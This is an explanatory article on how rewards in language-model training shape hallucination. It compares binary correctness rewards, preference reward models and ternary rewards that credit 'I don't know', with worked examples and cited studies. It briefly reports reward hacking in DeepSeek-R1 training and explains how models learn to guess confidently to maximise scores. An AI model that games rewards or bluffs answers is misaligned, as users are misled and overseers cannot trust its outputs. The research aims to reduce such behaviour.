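# Rewarding language models for handling uncertainty well, to reduce hallucination

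## What is a hallucination, and how does a reward change what a language model says?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. They answer most everyday questions well, but they also state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as facts, so a reader can't tell the two apart from the wording. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. One way to reduce them is to change the reward, which is the score a training program gives to each output. Training pushes the model towards outputs that score higher. Most rewards give higher scores to correct or pleasing answers. A behaviour-oriented reward also depends on what the model does with a question it cannot answer.

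OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that post, gives an example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn. An abstention, such as "I don't know", would have been better.

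Some errors, such as a misspelt greeting, are not hallucinations because they assert nothing false about the world. Researchers also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or outside reality. Miscounting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" is an intrinsic hallucination, and the wrong birthdays are extrinsic.

Hallucinating is different from lying. A person who lies asserts what they believe to be false, usually so that someone else will believe it. The definition of hallucination refers only to the output and the facts, not to belief or intent. Showing that a model lied would take evidence that it internally represented the right answer and stated another, and finding that evidence requires different tests.

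### From raw text to answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives high probability to the word that comes next. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how a base model continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order and notes on the calendar. A model that has been through the later stages also names Bush, but then gives his dates in office and stops.

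Those later stages are called post-training. Developers usually start with instruction tuning, which continues training the model to predict the next word, now on questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model produces its own answers and a reward function scores them. The score can come from two different sources.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences by giving each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward therefore reflects which answers people preferred, even if nobody checked whether those answers were true.

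In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer by comparing it with a reference solution or running tests on it. The reward is usually 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, a rule given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). This works for mathematics, code and short factual questions, whose answers a program can check.

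Developers often use both. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules to score answers to reasoning problems and reward models to score responses to general requests. They did not use reward models for the reasoning problems because they had seen reward hacking there, meaning that training raised the score without producing what the designers wanted.

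### One question through a training step

A reward is only a number, so training needs a procedure that uses it to change the model's behaviour. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question.

Take the birthday question again, and suppose the training program holds the correct date. First the model samples a group of answers; Guo and colleagues used 16 per question. Sampling involves chance, so the answers differ. Say that 4 give the right date, 10 give wrong dates and 2 say "I don't know". The program then scores them: 1 for each right date, 0 for everything else. GRPO converts each reward r into an "advantage":

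A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right date gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other twelve answers gets −0.58. In the last step, the program adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It keeps the adjustment small by limiting the benefit of shifting an answer's probability in a single update and by penalising drift away from a reference copy of the model. The program repeats this process thousands of times with other questions.

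The two abstentions got the same advantage, −0.58, as the ten wrong dates, which is why a reward of this kind favours guessing. If all 16 answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Lambert reports that, for this reason, many developers keep only training problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

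### Why some ignorance survives pretraining

Even a language model trained on plenty of clean text can have gaps in its knowledge of some kinds of fact, for statistical reasons. OpenAI compares this to training a program on millions of labelled photographs of pets. The program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would fail however good it was, because nothing in a photograph reveals a birthday. Similarly, language models make fewer spelling errors as they grow because spelling follows patterns, but they can't work out an arbitrary date from patterns.

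The formal version of this point depends on calibration. Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 30 per cent chance of rain on 100 days. The forecaster is calibrated at that level if it rains on about 30 of them. Rain on 60 would mean the forecasts were far too low. Full calibration requires this match at every level, including 10 and 90 per cent. Similarly, when a calibrated model states its confidence, about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right.

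A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every morning is calibrated but nearly useless. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the earlier paper, gives the extreme case of a model that gets every answer wrong but has no calibration error, because it assigns zero confidence to each answer.

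Pretraining produces a related kind of calibration. It pushes the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text towards how often those pieces appear in the training data. In ordinary writing, "was born on" is followed by a date and hardly ever by "I don't know". A base model that reproduces this pattern will also supply a date. If the person is missing from its data, that date is a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

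Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's rate of hallucination on arbitrary facts is, roughly, at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the data, the model should err on at least 20 per cent of such facts. The bound uses this share because, by an old estimator of Alan Turing's, the share of items that appear once in a sample approximates the probability that the next item will be one the sample never contained. If a corpus mentions many birthdays only once, for instance in a single obituary, many other birthdays are missing from it altogether.

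The exact theorem subtracts three terms from that share, which depend on the number of possible wrong answers, the size of the training data and any miscalibration. With 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples, the first two terms total about 2 percentage points. The third is zero for a calibrated model, so the floor in the example is nearer 18 per cent than 20. The paper also gives a procedure whose error rate is close to the floor, so the bound could not be much higher.

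This result follows from a link between generating statements and judging whether they are valid. Any language model can be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice that classifier's error rate on a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors. When no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the classifier must make many mistakes, so the model must also generate many errors.

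The theorem assumes a simplified setting in which the training text has no errors and facts are random and independent of each other. Real corpora contain mistakes, which should make hallucination worse. The bound also doesn't account for every hallucination. Models quite often invent book and article references, although most publications are mentioned several times. The paper attributes this to other causes, such as a network being a poor substitute for a database.

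Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by experiment. They trained very simple word-pair models on film facts and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100 per cent, hallucination rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Miscalibration also rose, so the hallucination rate could stay below that share without breaking the bound. Small neural language models fine-tuned on invented biographies showed the same tendency. The models were tiny by current standards and the facts were artificial, so the results support the mechanism but don't measure the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot.

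The miscalibration term allows a model to avoid errors by matching its training text poorly. A model that answered everything with "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match that text very badly. Post-training can break the match, and it should aim for a different kind of calibration, in which the model's confidence matches how often its answers are true.

### What a reward can and cannot change

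Suppose the training data contains no information about Kalai's birthday, so the model's guesses are spread evenly over the year. The chance that at least one of 16 guesses is right is about 4 per cent. In the other 96 per cent of groups, a reward for correctness gives every guess a zero and the update changes nothing. When a guess is right, the update makes that date more likely, and with enough repetition the model could learn it. This would not teach the model the birthdays of people who never appear in a training question.

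If an abstention earns more than a wrong date, a group with 14 wrong dates and 2 abstentions gives each abstention an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong date −0.38. Training on this group makes the model more likely to say "I don't know" to this question and, if the habit carries over, to others like it, but does not teach it the birthday. A reward for handling uncertainty therefore changes what the model does when it lacks a fact, without supplying the fact.

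Reinforcement learning can make a model right more often where the answer can be worked out. Guo and colleagues raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent with little more than a reward for correct final answers. Recall of scattered facts barely changed over their later stages of training. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, their first reinforcement-learned model got 30.3 per cent right, and the finished DeepSeek-R1, after several more stages, got 30.1. Over the same stages, the score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well people would like a model's answers, rose from 24.7 to 87.6. The stages were not designed to test factual recall, so these results only suggest that such training does less for recall than for problems a model can work out.

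### Counting three outcomes

Once abstention is possible, a factual question has three outcomes: correct, wrong and abstained. Here are two imaginary models on the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 30 | 20 |
| Abstained | 10 | 60 |
| Accuracy (correct, out of all questions) | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 30% | 20% |
| Wrong, out of attempted answers | 33% (30 of 90) | 50% (20 of 40) |

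Model A is more accurate. Model B gives fewer wrong answers in total, so it does better on the second measure. But when Model B answers, it is wrong half the time, and Model A does better on the third measure. Writers use "hallucination rate" for both the second and third measures, so a claim that one model hallucinates less than another means little unless readers know what the wrong answers were divided by. A model can also reduce its wrong answers to zero by never answering.

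A model can also be more accurate than another and still do worse on both of the other measures. OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its models. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent of the questions right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 52 per cent. Of the questions it attempted, o4-mini got 76 per cent wrong, compared with 54 per cent for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

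The newer model may have abstained because it lacked the answers, or it may have withheld some it could have got right. Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison and got similar results, with GPT-5-mini answering 16.0 per cent of questions correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly. When they added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, its abstentions fell from 63.2 to 1.5 per cent. Correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the extra attempts were correct. Under the same instruction, o4-mini got 20.2 per cent right, against 21.8 for GPT-5-mini. The two models could therefore recall about equally much, and the large gap in their original error rates came almost entirely from how often each guessed instead of abstaining when it didn't know the answer.

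## Why does rewarding correct or fluent answers teach a model to guess?

In the birthday example, "I don't know" earned the same reward as a wrong date. Kalai and colleagues base a general explanation of persistent hallucination on this equal scoring. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. They also reviewed ten influential tests and found that nearly all use this grading. They argue, but did not measure, that developers shape models to do well on such tests, although some experiments provide relevant evidence. Rewards learned from human preferences also encourage guessing, because people tend to prefer confident text and the reward model learns that preference.

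### Why a guess beats an abstention

A binary grader scores each response 1 or 0, and gives every abstention 0. Suppose a model knows the grading is binary but isn't certain which answer will earn the 1. Whatever the model believes about the possible answers, abstaining never has the highest expected score (Observation 1 in OpenAI's 2025 preprint).

The proof is short. An answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its expected score is simply its chance of being right. An abstention has an expected score of 0. There are finitely many possible answers and the grader accepts at least one of them, so their chances of being right add up to at least 1. They can't all be zero. Some answer a therefore satisfies

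expected score of a = P(a is right) > 0 = expected score of "I don't know"

and giving that answer beats abstaining. With n possible answers, the best of them has a chance of at least 1/n. Even a model with no idea of someone's birthday can expect about 1/365 of a point from naming a date.

Suppose the model's best answer has a 10 per cent chance of being right. Guessing has an expected score of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, against 0 for abstaining. Over 1,000 questions like this, guessing would earn about 100 points and produce about 900 false statements, none of which would lower the score.

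Suppose two models with the same knowledge each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The model that abstains on those 40 scores 60 and makes no false statements. The one that guesses ranks higher because it scores about 64, even though it makes about 36 false statements.

The same reasoning applies during training, because the usual reward in RLVR is also a binary grader. If a group of 16 sampled responses to one question contains 8 abstentions and 8 attempts, each attempt with a 10 per cent chance of being right, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one attempt is right. If exactly one is, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87 and each of the other 15 responses −0.26. The eight attempts then have a combined advantage of about +2.07 and the eight abstentions −2.07, so training tends to reinforce whatever the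 attempts have in common, including the choice to attempt an answer. If no attempt is right, which happens 43 per cent of the time, the group has no effect. An abstention can never get a positive advantage under this reward.

Observation 1 describes the best strategy, which training may not find. It also applies only when an acceptable answer exists. If a question has no answer and the grader gives 0 to every response, guessing and abstaining score the same. In some tests, abstaining is the correct option. For example, one question in a test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct choice is that nobody can tell. The proof still covers models that can search the web, because guessing is better than abstaining whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

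### How the leading benchmarks grade "I don't know"

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores. In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards to find out how common binary grading is. Two combine existing benchmarks and two each report a single benchmark of their own, for a total of ten distinct benchmarks.

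| Benchmark | What it tests | Main scoring method | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Program checks each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Language model applies a rubric | Partial |
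| BBH | 23 difficult mixed tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing software | Tests run on the repaired program | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match with a reference | None |

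WildBench, the one exception, may still favour guessing. On its scale of 1 to 10, a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly made-up answer. Kalai and colleagues inferred this from the rubric's wording, not from the scores of actual abstentions.

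In four of the ten benchmarks, a language model grades the answers, and such graders sometimes accept wrong answers, especially long ones. This further increases the expected score from guessing. If a grader accepted 5 per cent of wrong answers, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.145 instead of 0.1.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. One of the two combined leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. The other, Stanford's HELM, draws on a collection of hundreds of tests, a fraction of which allow abstention. The problem also matters less for some of the ten than for others. IFEval includes tasks such as writing a summary of more than 300 words without commas, where "I don't know" would hardly ever be a sensible response. The count is good evidence that well-known leaderboards gave no credit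 for abstention in 2025, but it doesn't establish how much of the pressure on developers came from them.

### From leaderboards to trained models

In its post on hallucination, OpenAI claims that scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. It accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", since a leaderboard doesn't adjust a model's parameters. But developers choose between many versions of a model, trained on different data or with different methods. If they keep the versions with the highest accuracy, and some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses, they keep models that guess.

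This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues mostly assert it. They point out that Google and OpenAI publish their models' results on many of the ten benchmarks, which shows that the companies care about the scores, but not that either ever rejected a version for abstaining too often. Santosh Vempala, one of the researchers, described the OpenAI work in a talk as "entirely theoretical".

The journal version added an experiment that measures how much abstaining lowers a model's benchmark score. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four commercial models on SimpleQA, with and without a consistency check. With the check, each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and otherwise the model abstained. The error rates below come from subtracting published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

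| Model | Correct, without → with precaution | Wrong, without → with precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The precaution removed between a third and about two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it in all four cases. The experiment covers one precaution on one benchmark and involves no training. It shows that the incentive exists, but not how developers respond to it.

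In OpenAI's comparison of two models, o4-mini got 24 per cent of the questions right and 75 per cent wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. Accuracy counts only the right answers, so it ranks o4-mini higher. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

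The comparison is also evidence against the idea that leaderboards determine what developers do. OpenAI released the newer model even though it was less accurate on this test, and the company's published guidelines for model behaviour treat a wrong answer as worse than no answer. The two models differ in more than their tendency to abstain, so the figures can't show that leaderboards made o4-mini guess.

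The case against correctness rewards doesn't depend on leaderboards, since a developer may give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else just because a program can calculate it. Observation 1 applies directly to that reward, and experiments can test whether models trained on it stop abstaining.

### What correctness training did to refusals

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) ran such an experiment. They trained four open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using the reinforcement learning method Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Two were base models and two were already instruction-tuned. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

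The researchers then tested the models on questions that have no answer. One set contained 600 mathematical word problems written by people (UMWP), and another 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located (SelfAware). For a third set, they had a language model, o3-mini, alter competition problems to make them unsolvable, and people checked the 246 problems used for testing. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers, starting with 1, on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is given. The altered version omits that the numbers start with 1, so many answers are possible. In the example the researchers print, a model trained only for correctness assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

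After training, all four models refused less often on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the unanswerable word problems fell from 30 per cent to 8 per cent. Refusal rates fell to 2 per cent or less in nine of the twelve combinations of model and test set. The researchers call this loss the "hallucination tax" of training for correctness.

They also tried replacing a tenth of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarding only refusals on those. The reward for solvable problems stayed the same. The table shows refusal rates on the unanswerable questions after each kind of training.

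| Model | Training | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| | With 10% unsolvable | 81% | 94% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correctness only | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| | With 10% unsolvable | 85% | 99% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correctness only | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| | With 10% unsolvable | 79% | 70% | 75% |
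| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Correctness only | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| | With 10% unsolvable | 4% | 35% | 1% |

For the three larger models, this is good evidence that the reward caused the lack of refusals, because the same models, trained with the same algorithm, refused often once some refusals were rewarded. The smallest model needed a larger share of unsolvable problems, and its refusal rate rose to about 90 per cent when such problems made up 30 per cent of the training set. Accuracy on solvable mathematics usually fell by 5 percentage points or less, but the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of only 40 competition problems. When half the training problems were unsolvable, the Llama model's average accuracy fell from about 36 to 25 per cent.

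Song and colleagues interpret the rise in refusals on factual questions as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but their tests don't settle that. All the solvable problems in the evaluation were mathematical or scientific, so a model that had started refusing almost all factual questions would also have scored close to 100 per cent on the unanswerable ones.

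The fall in refusals also has limits as evidence. The models didn't refuse very often to begin with. The program counted a refusal only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" in the box for its final answer, so a response explaining that the problem lacked information could count as a guess. The study shows that training for correctness on solvable problems can make models abstain less often on problems that nobody can answer because a premise is missing. Those problems are different from questions whose answers a particular model happens not to know, such as a person's birthday, which the study didn't test.

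### Doesn't a better model make fewer mistakes?

Rewarding correct answers can also reduce hallucination, because a model that gets more questions right makes fewer errors. In an example from OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many times D appears in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to give correct answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. OpenAI's researchers also accept that post-training has reduced some hallucinations, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories repeated from the training data.

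Whether training for correctness raises or lowers a model's number of errors depends on how often the model abstained before. Suppose training raises the number of questions it can answer from 60 in 100 to 80, and it guesses at the other 20 with a 10 per cent chance of being right on each. It will get about 18 wrong. If, before training, it guessed at all 40 questions it couldn't answer, it got about 36 wrong, so training halved its errors. If it abstained on all 40, it got none wrong, so training made it hallucinate more even though it can now answer more questions.

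More capability helps only with questions that a model can learn to answer. If the answer isn't available, as with a birthday that nobody recorded, even a larger or better-trained model can only abstain or guess. Detecting that an answer is missing can also be easier than learning the answer. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can simply say so, while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

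### When people's preferences supply the reward

A preference reward can score a confident wrong answer higher than an honest abstention, or even higher than a correct answer that expresses doubt. It can therefore encourage guessing more than a reward that gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score.

This follows from the loss that developers reduce when they train a reward model on people's choices between two responses:

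−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where R is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a difference in scores into a probability. The truth of the responses doesn't appear in the formula. Imagine 100 pairs in which the two responses are equally accurate, but one is assertive and the other cautious, and people choose the assertive one 70 times. The loss is lowest when the assertive response scores higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The reward model has then learned to add 0.85 for an assertive tone, and training will push a language model to adopt it.

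People do seem to judge text this way. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected ratings of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. One group of people rated the overall quality of each text while another marked specific kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because a refusal is obvious while a factual error takes effort to find.

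In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively or cautiously. They compared the factual errors crowdworkers found with those from their own careful check of 300 examples. Crowdworkers missed errors in general, especially in assertive text. They judged the cautious texts to contain more factual errors than texts written without instructions about tone, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, but they received the lowest quality ratings.

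Across all the texts, assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that this alone doesn't show which causes which, since better answers may sound more assertive. The comparison with the careful check is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the tone deliberately. Its weakness is that the people who did the checking had also designed the experiment.

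### From the reward model to the language model

Reward models trained on such judgements learn to favour confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took responses from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to the end of each. The two reward models they examined in detail consistently gave a higher reward to a response with a confidence score of 7 to 10 than to the same response with a score of 0 to 3, even when the response was the worse of its original pair.

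Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that the problem persists in newer reward models, including the one that led a major leaderboard for them. They compared direct answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". An ideal reward model that can do the task would rank the four possibilities in this order:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

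All five reward models ranked wrong answers in the wrong order, significantly preferring direct ones to hedged ones. Adding the hedge to correct answers also made the reward models 22.6 per cent less accurate, on average, at picking them over wrong answers. When a reward model makes that mistake, a language model would receive a higher reward for a confident wrong answer than for a hedged correct one.

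Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated hedged from direct answers, and removed it before the model calculated its score. Each reward model now preferred direct wording where it had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and the hedge where it had ranked them incorrectly. This suggests that the reward models contained some information about when they were likely to be wrong, which their preference for direct answers had hidden. The researchers tested only one form of hedging and did not, in this experiment, train a language model on the corrected rewards.

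The results for length are less uniform than those for direct wording, which earned a higher reward in all five models. An older reward model preferred long, detailed solutions to school mathematics problems. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that preference, overcorrected and sometimes chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one.

Evidence suggests that the preference also reaches the trained language model. Leng and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with PPO and ordinary reward models. This generally improved the models' accuracy but worsened their calibration. The researchers then adjusted the reward models to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. Training with the adjusted reward models gave lower calibration error at similar accuracy. Since the change was in the reward, this is fairly direct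 evidence that the original reward had caused some of the overconfidence.

Comparisons of released models suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while models trained with RLHF did the opposite. Some of the RLHF models had also been instruction-tuned, which may explain part of the difference.

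RLHF doesn't remove all useful information about uncertainty. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) confirms that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of the probabilities a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave its answers. But when researchers asked several strong RLHF models to state their confidence in words or numbers, the stated confidence was often better calibrated than the models' internal probabilities. This is compatible with the results of Leng and colleagues, who compared stated confidence before and after training, because stated confidence can get worse during RLHF and still be a better guide than internal probabilities.

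## What happens when "I don't know" earns its own reward?

A model can learn to guess when abstentions and wrong answers score the same. One remedy is a ternary reward, which is highest for a correct answer, lowest for a wrong one and in between for an abstention. Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019) proposed this reward in *Learning When Not to Answer* for a system that answered questions by searching a graph of linked facts. They settled on a neutral score for abstaining because a system that earned as much for abstaining as for a correct answer learned to abstain every time.

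### When answering pays

Let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong answer −L and an abstention r. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

An abstention earns r for certain. Answering is better when p(1 + L) − L is greater than r, which means when

p > (r + L) / (1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 1 for a wrong answer and a reward of r = 0 for abstaining, the model should answer only if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. A guess with a 10 per cent chance has an expected reward of −0.8. Suppose again that two models each know 60 answers out of 100, and that one abstains on the other 40 while the other guesses and gets 4 right. The guessing model wins by 64 to 60 under the binary reward, but with the penalty it scores 64 − 36 = 28, and the model that abstains still scores 60.

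| Reward for a wrong answer (−L) | Reward for abstaining (r) | Answer only above | Correct answers that offset one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| −1 | −0.25 | 37.5% | 0.6 |
| −1 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| −1 | 0.3 | 65% | 1.9 |
| −10 | 0 | 91% | 10 |
| −1 | 1 | 100% | No number is enough |

The last column compares correct and wrong answers with abstaining. A correct answer gains 1 − r and a wrong one loses r + L, so one wrong answer cancels (r + L)/(1 − r) correct ones. Choosing r and L therefore amounts to choosing this ratio, which sets how heavily wrong answers are penalised. This is clearest in GRPO, which standardises rewards within each group, so adding the same amount to all three rewards or multiplying them all by the same positive number has no effect. Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −0.25 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer train a model exactly as 1, 0 and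 −0.6 would. A developer who uses the binary reward in the top row is also choosing a ratio, in this case zero.

The formula describes a model that maximises its reward perfectly, but training can stop well short of that. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. This puts the threshold at 100 per cent, so the model should have declined every question it wasn't certain about. But it kept attempting questions, and on PopQA, a test of factual recall, its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that correct answers already earned the full reward, so the smallest change that raised the reward was to replace wrong answers with expressions of uncertainty.

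The birthday example had 4 right dates, 10 wrong ones and 2 abstentions. Under a ternary reward of 1 for a right date, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, each right date gets an advantage of +1.60, each abstention +0.44 and each wrong date −0.73. Under the binary reward, each abstention got −0.58. If 10 dates had been right and 4 wrong, the ternary reward would have given each abstention −0.44. This reward gives abstentions a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which is the 50 per cent threshold applied to a sample.

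### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this reward of +1, 0 and −1 to train two instruction-tuned open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with GRPO. For comparison, it also trained both models with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions supplied with web pages that may contain the answer. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reused the training set, reports that it had only 656 questions.

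The prompt told the models to answer "I don't know" if they were uncertain, and a larger language model checked each answer against a reference. The researchers compared TruthRL with six alternatives:

- prompting the original model, without further training;
- supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers;
- rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which trains the model on its own successful reasoning;
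- R-Tuning, which changes the reference answer to "I don't know" if the model failed a question in all of 256 attempts;
- RLHF;
- reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), an earlier method for teaching models to refuse unknown questions.

These are the results for Llama on CRAG with the web pages supplied. The abstention rates here and in the next table are 100 minus the sum of the published rates of correct and wrong answers.

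| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| RFT | 45.1% | 48.8% | 6.1% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The evaluation also included three tests the models hadn't trained on: Natural Questions, whose questions are about single facts, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several. Averages over all four tests show the same pattern, whether the models had documents to consult or answered from memory.

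| Model and setting | Prompting: correct / wrong / abstained | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Llama, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

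The binary reward produced the most correct answers and nearly eliminated abstention. Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward lowered the share of correct answers by 6 to 10 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 29 to 58 points. When Llama was given documents, 48 per cent of the answers it attempted were wrong after binary training and 30 per cent after ternary training. Random abstention would have left that rate unchanged, so the model was mostly withholding answers that would have been wrong. On a set of difficult CRAG questions that almost no method got right, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5 per cent of the time, while the binary model was wrong on nearly all of them.

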